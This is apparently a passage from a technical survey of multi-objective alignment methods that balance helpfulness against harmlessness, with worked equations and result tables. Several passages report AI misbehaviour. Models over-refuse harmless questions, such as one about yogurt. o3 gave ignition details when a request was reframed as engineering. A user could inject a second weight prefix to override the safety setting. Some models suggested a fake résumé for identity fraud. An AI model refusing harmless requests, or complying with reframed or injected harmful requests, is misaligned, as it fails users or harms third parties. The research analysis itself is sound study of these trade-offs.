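$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{w_1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\Delta_2\right)\right]$$

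where $\Delta_2$ is the chosen answer's reward gap on the second value. Apart from the factor $1/w_1$, the only difference from DPO is the last term, the *margin*. If the second value also supports the chosen answer, $\Delta_2$ is positive and the policy has to favour that answer more strongly before the loss becomes small. If the second value opposes the chosen answer, a weaker preference is enough.

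The second value changes only the size of the training step on each pair, as the lemma behind Reward Consistency shows. In Xu and colleagues' gradient, that size depends on a weight equal to one minus the value of $\sigma$ in the loss. Before training, the weight is $\sigma(w_2\Delta_2/w_1)$. The table gives this starting weight for three gaps and three settings of $w_1$, with $w_2 = 1 - w_1$.

| Gap on the second value | $w_1 = 0.9$ | $w_1 = 0.5$ | $w_1 = 0.2$ |
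|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.56 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.44 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |

With equal weights, a pair that the second value supports starts with about seven times the influence of a pair that it opposes. MODPO therefore acts as a soft filter that reduces the influence of conflicting pairs without removing them. With most of the weight on the second value, it behaves almost like a hard filter. Xu and colleagues used $w_1 = 0.9$ when they ran MODPO as a baseline for their own method, and at that setting it barely differs from DPO.

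Unlike a filter, MODPO still uses a conflicting pair to push the policy gently towards the chosen answer, even though the weighted sum may favour the rejected one. The author's own calculation shows how MODPO can still reach the right policy. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 1 on the first value and loses by 2 on the second. With equal weights, the weighted gap is −0.5, so training should move the policy towards B. If 1,000 people judge the first value, Bradley–Terry predicts that about 731 choose A and 269 choose B. The labels for A each start with a weight of 0.12, for a total push of about 87. The labels for B, where the chosen answer leads by 2 on the second value, each start with a weight of 0.88, for a total of about 237, so the policy moves towards B.

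This correction comes entirely from the minority labels. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the policy has to learn the balance from similar pairs with the opposite label. A developer who removes minority labels as noise before training may remove the signal MODPO needs to reverse a preference.

MODPO takes much less compute than multi-objective RLHF. Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that MODPO used 4.0 GPU-hours per model against 13.8 on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs, and 9.4 against 34.0 on a long-form question-answering task, with results that matched or beat those of multi-objective RLHF. The developer can train the margin's reward model once and reuse it for every set of weights, but must train a separate policy for each set.

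### A limit instead of a weight

A fixed sum lets enough helpfulness pay for any amount of harm. Some developers would rather set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were early in applying this idea to language models. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, and set the objective

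$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is.

Setting a limit on harm requires an absolute measure of it, but preference pairs show only how two answers compare. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to label each answer as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

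To enforce the limit, they trained the policy on $R - \lambda C$ and adjusted the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit, so harm counts for more, and falls when the policy is within the limit, so training can concentrate on helpfulness. At any moment this is a weighted sum with $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the weight on helpfulness, but that share changes in response to the policy's average cost.

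Dai and colleagues put a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this training, with people searching for new failures before the second and third rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Both human raters and GPT-4 also found the final model more helpful. The three rounds also added new data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. A separate experiment tested the multiplier more directly by replacing it with seven fixed settings, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme settings improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the best middle settings, 1 and 2, did worse than the moving multiplier in GPT-4's judgment.

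The limit applies only to the average cost, so individual answers can exceed it. In the three-answer example, let the cost be 0.5 minus harmlessness, so that careful help costs −0.2 and full compliance costs 0.5. With $d = 0$ and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the most helpful policy within the limit gives careful help 71% of the time and complies in full 29% of the time. The safety margin on the careful answers offsets the dangerous ones. Setting $d = 0.2$ removes this margin, so the best policy always gives careful help. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every answer but moved to the average because the stricter version is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

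*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the trained model is not guaranteed to meet even the average limit, and replaces it with a limit that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors, RAD and SafeDPO. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only its average, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning.

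A limit also creates little pressure to improve once the model meets it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied Safe RLHF to a version of Mistral-7B that was already fairly safe. Its helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but the share of harmless answers stayed at about 68–69%. They suspect the starting model was so close to meeting the limit that the weight on harmlessness quickly fell. If so, the method worked as designed, and the limit was too loose. The developer still has to choose the limit $d$, which is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight.

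### Switching between rewards, or multiplying them

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, also had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and switched between them instead of always adding their scores. Dai and colleagues classed this method among those whose balance developers have to adjust by hand. A simple switch might score an answer on safety if its safety score is below 0.5, and on helpfulness otherwise. Careful help then scores 0.7, while refusing and complying both score 0. Helpfulness can no longer make up for an unsafe answer, but the score jumps at the threshold, so a tiny error in the safety score can change which value counts.

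OpenAI described a smoother alternative in August 2025. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach was fragile. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly different words.

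In the new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a *safe-completion* that stays at a general level, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the answer itself. One grader gives it a safety score $s$ and another a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

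Refusing and complying both score 0 in the three-answer example, and careful help scores 0.49. The weak compromise at (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.16, so it now ranks above both extremes, which is impossible with any weighted sum. The trade-off between the values also depends on the answer. For an answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, a small gain in safety raises the score ten times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. At (0.7, 0.7), the two gains raise it equally.

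The product avoids one problem with weighted sums, because doubling every value of either score would not change how it ranks answers. But the ranking does depend on where each scale has its zero. If a bare refusal earned $h = 0.5$ instead of 0, it would score 0.5 and beat careful help. This matters because OpenAI's helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal and a safer alternative. How generously the grader scores such refusals therefore partly sets the balance between the two scores, as the weights do in a sum.

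Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and graded four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. They also report that answers were more helpful and failures less severe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter public account, presents the method as a successor to the rule-based rewards the company developed for GPT-4.

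These are a developer's results on its own product, mostly graded by a model. The helpfulness averages include only answers graded safe, so the two models' averages cover different sets of answers. If one model answers a difficult request unsafely and the other answers it safely but vaguely, only the vague answer is counted. The controlled comparison is still better evidence than the one between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe answers that explain and suggest alternatives, though its own method changes how refusals read without changing which requests the model refuses.

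### When the scales do not match

Doubling the harmlessness scores turns a nominal 50–50 weighting into one-third helpfulness and two-thirds harmlessness. The total weight on the rewards also grows by half, which weakens the relative penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In practice, reward models differ in scale. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two copies' average helpfulness scores differed by about 17 points and their average harmlessness scores by about 25. By that rough measure, equal weights would give harmlessness about 1.5 times the influence of helpfulness.

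A developer can rescale the rewards before adding them. Li and colleagues instead rescale the gradients, the directions in which each value would move the model's parameters. Their method, GAPO, builds on an older algorithm, MGDA, which finds a step that improves every value at once. MGDA improves all values at the same rate and gives the most influence to the value with the smallest gradient, which is often the one that needs the least improvement. GAPO divides each gradient by its length, or the square of its length, before computing the common step, so values with larger gradients improve faster. A variant, P-GAPO, divides each gradient by its length and then adds the results using the developer's weights, so changing a reward's units no longer changes its influence.

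On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO scored 7.48 on helpfulness and 7.92 on harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. These scores came from the same reward models used to train GAPO, so a method that exploits those models' mistakes would score too high. GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF, but on only 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. P-GAPO generally beat the ordinary weighted sum when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, and did slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. With more uneven weights, training is closer to optimizing a single value, so a method for balancing values can help less.

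### When the gradients conflict

Two values' gradients can still conflict after their scales are matched. Suppose the loss for value 1 has gradient $g_1 = (1, 0)$, the loss for value 2 has gradient $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is $g_0 = (0.68, 0.16)$. A small step in the direction $-g_0$ reduces the first loss at a rate of 0.68 but increases the second at a rate of 0.28, although a step in a different direction would reduce both.

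Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, propose a correction called RACO. It uses no reward models, only pairs with a separate label for each value. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute a DPO loss for each value on a batch of pairs, and the gradient $g_i$ of each loss.
2. Add the gradients with the developer's weights to get $g_0$.
3. Find correction weights $p_i$, non-negative and summing to one, that minimize $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. This favours the values that the weighted step would serve worst.
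4. Clip each $p_i$ so that it is no larger than the developer's weight $w_i$.
5. Combine the gradients with the clipped weights, rescale the result to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and take a step against the total.

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the correction can move the step. In the example, $c = 0.4$ puts all of the correction on value 2. The corrected gradient is about (0.51, 0.38), which still reduces the first loss, at a rate of 0.51, and leaves the second almost unchanged.

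Chen and colleagues added clipping to an existing algorithm, CAGrad. They found that CAGrad could put so much of the correction on a lightly weighted value that it distorted the developer's priorities. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and step 3 gives 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes these to 0.3 and 0.2, and value 2's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. The rescaling in step 5 leaves that share at twice value 2's assigned weight. When all of the correction is on one value, as in the example above, the rescaling cancels the clipping completely.

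Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO settles, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which means no small step can improve every value at once. Ordinary training on the weighted loss also settles where that gradient is zero, so this guarantee gives RACO little advantage. The theorem does show that the correction does not undermine the developer's stated goal in the long run. Experiments are needed to show whether RACO settles at a better point or gets there sooner. A second theorem, for two values, shows that clipping increases the progress guaranteed at each step, but only compared with the same method without clipping.

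RACO also cannot resolve a conflict within a single pair. If response A is preferred for helpfulness and B for harmlessness, the two DPO losses use opposite labels for the pair, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Any gain has to come from the rest of the batch, where a change in the model's parameters can help on some pairs without hurting on others.

The first experiments used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators' preferences set the label for quality, and the shorter summary always won on conciseness. The two labels disagreed on 60% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared RACO with the plain weighted loss and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. Across five weight settings, RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models. With 80% of the weight on quality, it was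 the only method that also improved conciseness on the Llama model. These curves measure how strongly each model favours the winning summary in held-out pairs, not the summaries it writes. When two judge models assessed generated summaries, RACO also had the better curve for quality against faithfulness.

The safety results are more mixed. On BeaverTails, with four Qwen and Gemma models, RACO again had a better overall trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, according to judge models. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 pick the better answer while prioritizing harmlessness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won more than half of the comparisons against both rivals on every model. With less weight on helpfulness, its win rate sometimes fell below half, to as low as 43%. They attribute this to the judge's instruction to prioritize harmlessness, since RACO gave up a little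 harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts. If that was the number, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and many of the win rates are compatible with a tie.

RACO's advantage was largest with lopsided weights, where P-GAPO did worse than the plain sum. The two results don't contradict each other, since the methods, baselines and measures all differ, but developers can't draw a simple rule from them about when correcting the gradients is worthwhile. RACO also adds a setting to tune, $c$, which Chen and colleagues chose separately for different kinds of model, with values from 0.4 to 0.8.

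### One set of weights for everybody

None of these methods determines whose weights to use. A model trained with $w = 0.5$ is a worse fit for people who would choose 0.2 or 0.8. Correcting the gradients only helps the model match the developer's chosen weights more closely.

How much this matters depends on the answers available. In the three-answer example, someone who puts 0.8 of the weight on helpfulness gives full compliance a score of 0.8 and careful help 0.7. Someone who puts 0.2 on helpfulness gives a refusal 0.8 and careful help 0.7. A model that always gives careful help therefore scores only 0.1 below each person's preferred answer. Without the careful answer, the model has to refuse or comply, and either choice scores 0.6 below what one of them prefers. A single set of weights is therefore easier to defend when training can find answers that do well on both values.

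Zhou, Liu and colleagues train a separate model for each of several reward weightings, six in their safety experiments, so that different groups can use different models. Each additional value multiplies the number of weightings to cover, and each weighting needs its own training run. Stating the weights in the prompt would let one model cover every weighting.

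## Stating the weights in the prompt

In prompt conditioning, the developer trains one model on prompts that state how much weight to give each value. Whoever writes a prompt later can then set the weights for that request. The strongest argument for this approach is that careful people disagree about the weights, so the weights should be an instruction to the model rather than fixed during training.

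Stating the weights is also practical because it adds only a few words to the prompt. Few developers could train a separate model for every weighting, since in steps of 0.1 there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two values, 66 for three and 286 for four. Merging separately trained models avoids most of that training, but Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that it takes a lot of computation if every query needs its own merge.

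### Writing scores into the prompt

The earliest of these methods for language models put target scores in the prompt instead of weights. SteerLM, published by Dong and colleagues in 2023, fine-tuned a model on answers labelled with a score for each of several attributes, so that a user could later request particular scores. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, object that SteerLM used only a few discrete scores, such as 0 to 10, and did not consider trade-offs between attributes. Their own method, Rewards-in-Context (RiC), works as follows:

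1. Score every answer in the dataset with one reward model per value. Rescale each value's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and round them to one decimal place.
2. Add the scores to the prompt, each after a marker for its value, and fine-tune the model to produce the answer that earned them.
3. Ask the model for answers near the Pareto frontier, by setting the target to the maximum on every value except one and to a random level on that one.
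4. Score the new answers, and discard any that fall at or below a threshold on every value. Yang and colleagues set each threshold at the 70th percentile.
5. Fine-tune again on the remaining answers and on original data selected in the same way. Repeat steps 3 to 5 if needed.

The first round of fine-tuning needs no preference pairs or filtering. A detailed answer to a dangerous request goes into the data with a high helpfulness score and a low harmlessness score, so nobody has to decide whether it was the better answer. Poor answers are also useful, because the model learns to associate them with their scores.

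At use, RiC has to translate a person's weights into target scores. The obvious rule sets each target in proportion to its weight, but with equal weights it requests a middling answer on both values even if a better one exists. For $N$ values, Yang and colleagues use

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + \min(1,\ N w_i)\,\big(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}\big)$$

where $R_i$ is the target and $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. Any value with at least an equal share of the weight gets the maximum target. The table shows the targets for two values, as percentages of each score's range.

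| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Proportional rule | RiC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 80%, 20% | 100%, 40% |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Yang and colleagues tested RiC on Llama-2 7B, using Anthropic-HH and a set of Reddit posts to summarize. RiC reached a better frontier than either multi-objective RLHF or merged models, and its own rule beat the proportional one. With two extra rounds, RiC took 153 GPU-hours, compared with 623 for merging two models and 1,477 for training five models by RLHF. The difference depends on the set-up, however. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) ran the same methods on BeaverTails, where RiC took about 20 GPU-hours and merging about 19.

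Controllable Preference Optimization (Guo and colleagues, 2024) combined target levels in the prompt with a DPO-style loss. Gupta and colleagues point out that the method needs every training answer to be scored on every value, whereas preference data for different values usually come in separate datasets.

### Training on the winner under stated weights

Gupta and colleagues put the weights in the prompt. Their method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), trains the model on its own answers. For each training prompt, it draws a random set of weights and adds a prefix such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model then generates two answers. A separate reward model for each value scores both answers without the prefix, and the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores is labeled as chosen. An ordinary DPO step then trains the model on that pair, with the prefix included in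 the prompt.

In the conflicting pair from the first section, answer A scores 1.0 higher than answer B on helpfulness but 0.6 lower on harmlessness.

| Prefix (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A's weighted advantage | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.52 | A |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.04 | A |
| 0.3, 0.7 | −0.12 | B |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −0.28 | B |

The first and last rows correspond to the two careful annotators. Without prefixes, doubling A's probability and halving B's would cut the loss on the label for A from 0.69 to 0.63, as in the first section, but raise the loss on the label for B to 0.76. The average loss would rise slightly, so the model does best by keeping its original probabilities. With prefixes, the model can favour A after the first prefix and B after the last, which cuts the loss to 0.63 on both labels.

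Only conflicting pairs can teach the model to respond to the weights, since a consistent pair has the same winner under every prefix. A developer who removes all the conflicting pairs before this kind of training removes the reason for stating weights at all. (In MO-ODPO the same two answers will rarely come up under two prefixes, because the model writes new ones each time. It has to learn the pattern across similar pairs.)

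The label doesn't reflect the size of the advantage, so advantages of 0.04 and 0.52 count the same. If A and B were the only possible answers, the model would learn to switch abruptly between them at a helpfulness weight of 0.375. Smoother control requires answers in between, such as careful partial help, or many pairs in which the preferred answer changes at different weights.

Conflicting pairs are common enough to learn from. Lee and colleagues used helpfulness and harmlessness reward models to score answers from a model not yet trained on either value. The two reward models ranked only 26% of pairs the same way, on both Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails. In the other 74%, the preferred answer depends on how the two values are weighted. By comparison, 60% of HelpSteer2 pairs failed Xu and colleagues' consistency test.

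However, two values can conflict on most pairs of responses without creating a trade-off for the weights to control. In one summarization test, the reward models for quality and faithfulness agreed on the ranking of only 44% of pairs. Yet a model given the weights in its prompt wrote nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separate models trained for each weighting differed only slightly. The two scores were almost unrelated, so training could probably find summaries that scored well on both.

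### What MO-ODPO achieved

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two small PaLM 2 models from Google. They traded off helpfulness against harmlessness on Anthropic-HH, and overall quality against factual support on Reddit summaries. They gave each method about the same compute and measured its answers at 11 weightings.

MO-ODPO's frontier lay beyond those of RiC, merged models trained by reinforcement learning, and a version of prompt conditioning that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Its points were fairly evenly spaced, so changing the weights changed the scores steadily. Merging two models trained separately with online DPO gave the highest score on each value but worse trade-offs at intermediate weights, because each model did badly on the other's value.

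The reward models used to measure these frontiers had also guided the training, so Gupta and colleagues added a check with a different judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It compared 1,000 answers from MO-ODPO with answers from each baseline. A method won only if it was better on one quality and at least tied on the other, and if the verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than the baselines', with the smallest lead over prompt conditioning by reinforcement learning. This is useful independent evidence that the answers were good, but weaker evidence of fine control, since the check covered only the weightings 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8.

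### Weak and uneven control

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), who propose a rival method based on merging in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, argue that prompt-based approaches "offer limited controllability" and often perform worse. They describe these approaches as supervised fine-tuning on prompts that contain weights, which roughly fits RiC but not MO-ODPO, which they cite in the same sentence. Still, Gupta and colleagues made much the same criticism of earlier prompt-based methods, and they concede that stated weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

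Experiments by Gupta and colleagues show how control can fail. They drew the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. All weightings are equally likely at $\alpha = 1$, extreme ones are more common below 1, and balanced ones are more common above 1. On Anthropic-HH, a low $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On the summaries, a high $\alpha$ produced a model that behaved much the same whatever the prefix. Gupta and colleagues say a suitable $\alpha$ easily avoids both failures, and found that 1.0 worked best for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for the summaries. But a developer has to find that setting again for each new combination of values.

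Lee and colleagues had a more serious problem when they reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama-2 7B. The model's scores barely changed with the weighting, even after they tried several learning rates, values of $\alpha$ and values of $\beta$, and trained for more epochs. They attribute this to their own set-up, because the original experiments trained for longer, on what they describe as a larger model, and updated all of its parameters instead of a small added set. They also suspect that the starting model matters most. If its two answers to a prompt barely differ on either value, changing the weighting doesn't change which one is preferred, so the model is never trained on a swapped label. Gupta and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which may have helped. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that good control depends on conditions a developer can't assume will hold.

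Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution of weights during training. The prompt begins with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each value. In each round, the algorithm tests a few weightings, makes the low-scoring ones more likely to be sampled, and then updates the policy by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward across weightings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best alternative, a merging method, and 0.02 for RiC. MAESTRO also matched or beat three fixed settings of $\alpha$ on both pairs of values tested, while no single fixed setting worked well on both. One weakness is that the algorithm can waste extra training on weightings that score low because no policy could do well on them.

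Some evidence suggests that the model learns to use the prefix in a fairly general way. Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then gave it prefixes about humour and helpfulness. Its scores varied over a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's did with the same prefixes. Only humour was new, since the model had already been trained on helpfulness.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, but tries to enforce them directly by adding a penalty when the policy's average rewards are too far from the weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average rewards should be near 0.8 and 0.2. In a toy task where an agent can either fish or gather wood, nine agents trained on plain weighted sums mostly pursued one of the two, while a single agent trained with the penalty divided its effort roughly as instructed.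 The paper also reports better control in language models, including at weights not used in training. However, the penalty also applies when a reward is too far above its weight, so it can discourage better answers.

The effect of stated weights depends on the scale of the reward models' scores, as it does with fixed weights. MO-ODPO rescales each reward to run from about 0 to 1, while MAESTRO trains the policy on the raw scores, so the same percentages can produce a different balance. Users would have to learn by trial and error what effect a given weight has.

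### Requests that the data cannot answer

A set of target scores may describe an answer that does not exist, whereas for any set of weights, some available answer has the highest weighted sum. RiC's rule translates equal weights into maximum target scores on both values, which no answer to the methamphetamine request could achieve.

Yang and colleagues found that scores in Anthropic-HH cluster near the middle, with few answers close to the frontier. Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.65 between helpfulness and harmlessness scores. From this correlation, I estimate that about one answer in 10,000 is in the top tenth on both, or about 16 in a dataset of 160,000, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. If the scores were unrelated, it would be one in 100.

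The defence of RiC is that it generates the missing data in its later rounds. These rounds improved the frontier, and tests with a single reward suggested that a model can sometimes exceed the scores it was trained on. But the model can only add answers it already writes occasionally. Gupta and colleagues found that RiC's scores spread out early in training and then stopped improving, while MO-ODPO's kept improving.

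Lee and colleagues also rescored every method's answers with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's frontier fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude that RiC had learned the quirks of particular reward models more than the values those models were meant to measure. Although RiC competes with their own method, the test is reasonably fair because they applied the same new scorers to all the existing answers.

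### Who may set the weight on safety

The case for letting people choose their own weights is strongest for qualities that affect only them, such as humour or length. It is weaker for harmlessness, because a harmful answer often hurts someone other than the user. A user who asks for help with a fraud and sets harmlessness to zero is also deciding how much harm to the victims should count.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could put harmful target scores in the prompt. They say every method of this kind has this problem, and they recommend additional checks and filters. A developer could instead write the prefix, fixing the weight on harmlessness and letting users divide the rest among other values. But because the prefix is ordinary text, a user could try writing a second one inside the request.

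Fixing the weights also doesn't reliably make answers safe. Gupta and colleagues asked three models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with 0.8 of the weight on helpfulness. MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks. The models trained with RiC and with prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning both suggested a fake résumé, though RiC's also mentioned the possible consequences. Setting a high weight on harmlessness for everyone can make models refuse innocent questions. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on Anthropic-HH did this, including with a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but a reward model kept out of training scored them lower.

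A stricter safeguard is to leave low harmlessness weights out of the training data, so that the model is never trained to ignore harm. This would probably help, but a model that can follow prefixes about values it was not trained on may also follow a request for "0% harmless". The developer would have to test the model on weights outside the permitted range before relying on the limit.

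## Training on pairs where the values agree

MODPO and RACO take the training pairs as given and change how much each one counts, but reweighting can't fix every pair. Suppose a pair on a dangerous request contains a detailed, harmful answer and a curt refusal. Depending on the label, training on this pair pushes the model towards complying or refusing, and the weight only changes how strongly. The developer wants an answer that is careful and still useful, but the pair doesn't contain one.

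On this view, the data has to change. A developer can remove the conflicting pairs or replace them with pairs in which one answer is better on every value. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* distinguishes methods that intervene when answers are written, when they are evaluated and when the model is optimized, and this approach moves the intervention to the first two stages. It is also convenient because ordinary DPO and most of its variants can use the new pairs without modification.

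### How much damage conflicting pairs do

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. They built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, then trained models on them with MODPO and with DPO soups, which trains one model per value and merges them. As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the Pareto frontier got steadily worse, both for helpfulness against harmlessness on BeaverTails and for correctness against verbosity on HelpSteer. At 90%, the frontier for DPO soups was close to the scores of the model before preference training.

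This is good evidence because the sets were the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the decline. The conflicting pairs were also identified from the datasets' own labels and ratings, so reward model errors can't have affected which pairs counted as conflicting.

The simplest way of combining two values, a weighted sum of two DPO losses, shows where the damage comes from. Let $z$ be the policy's implicit reward gap between the two answers. If the values favour opposite answers, the loss on the pair is

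$$-w_1 \log \sigma(z) - w_2 \log \sigma(-z),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(z) = w_1$. With equal weights, that again means no change from the starting model, so this pair pulls the policy back if other pairs teach it to prefer one of the answers. With $w_1 = 0.8$, the pair teaches a preference for the first answer, but only up to a predicted probability of 80%.

In the same experiment, removing conflicting pairs had a drawback. The frontier generally covered a narrower range, so changing the weights changed the models less. There may also be too many conflicting pairs to discard. They made up 53.83% of the BeaverTails pairs, and in HelpSteer their share grew from 11.86% with three values to 17.94% with five. Li and colleagues therefore write new answers instead of simply discarding the pairs.

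### What Lemma 1 proves

The theoretical case for consistent pairs rests on the lemma that Xu and colleagues offer in support of Reward Consistency. It covers MODPO and SPO, a variant that trains on one value after another. Take a pair whose label says that the chosen answer is better on value 1. Let $m$ be the margin by which the policy's implicit reward already favours that answer. Let $u = \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, the direction in which a change of parameters most increases the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The gradients of the loss without and with the second value are

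$$G_1 = -\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma(-m)\,u, \qquad G_{1+2} = -\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma\Big(-m + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\Delta_2\Big)\,u.$$

By Lemma 1, $G_1 \cdot (G_{1+2} - G_1) \ge 0$ if and only if the pair is consistent. Both gradients are multiples of $u$, so the sign of the product depends only on which of the two $\sigma$ terms is larger. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the second term is larger exactly when $\Delta_2$ is positive. This is the same reweighting that makes MODPO act as a soft filter.

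The algebra is correct, but the "only if" depends on using the same factor $\beta/w_1$ in both gradients. Ordinary DPO on value 1 would use $\beta$ alone. Compared with ordinary DPO, at equal weights and before any training, the second value enlarges the step for every pair with $\Delta_2$ above about −1.1, so mildly conflicting pairs would also pass the lemma's test.

A bigger problem is that the lemma doesn't include the policy's average score on the second value. The difference $G_{1+2} - G_1$ is the change the second value makes to a step on the first value's label, not the direction that would improve the second value. Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that consistent pairs satisfy the criterion, "thereby ensuring improvement across all objectives during optimization", but that improvement doesn't follow. Most of their experiments also use ordinary DPO, whose loss has no term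 for a second value, so the lemma doesn't directly describe them.

The author's example shows how training on a consistent pair can make a value worse. Suppose a model that is already very cautious has three possible answers to a risky request. In the training pair, careful help is preferred to sloppy help, which is less useful and more dangerous. Training quadruples the weight of careful help and cuts the weight of sloppy help to a quarter, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one.

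| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | 90% | 73.5% |
| Careful help | 0.7 | 0.7 | 8% | 26.1% |
| Sloppy help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.4% |

Average helpfulness rises from 0.06 to 0.18, but average harmlessness falls from 0.96 to 0.92. Harmlessness falls even though the chosen answer beats the rejected one on both values, because most of the probability it gains comes from refusals, which are not in the pair. Many people would still welcome this change.

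Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition that does concern average scores. Let $s$ be the combined score that training maximises, $\eta$ the size of a small step, and $\pi^+$ the policy after the step. Then the change in value $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}(r_i, s)\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

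A small enough training step improves a value if that value's score has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning the two tend to be high on the same answers. The covariance is over all the answers the policy gives, weighted by how often it gives them, rather than over the pairs in a dataset. In the example, training acts as if the combined score were 1 for careful help, −1 for sloppy help and 0 for refusal. This score's covariance with harmlessness is −0.0056, so harmlessness falls.

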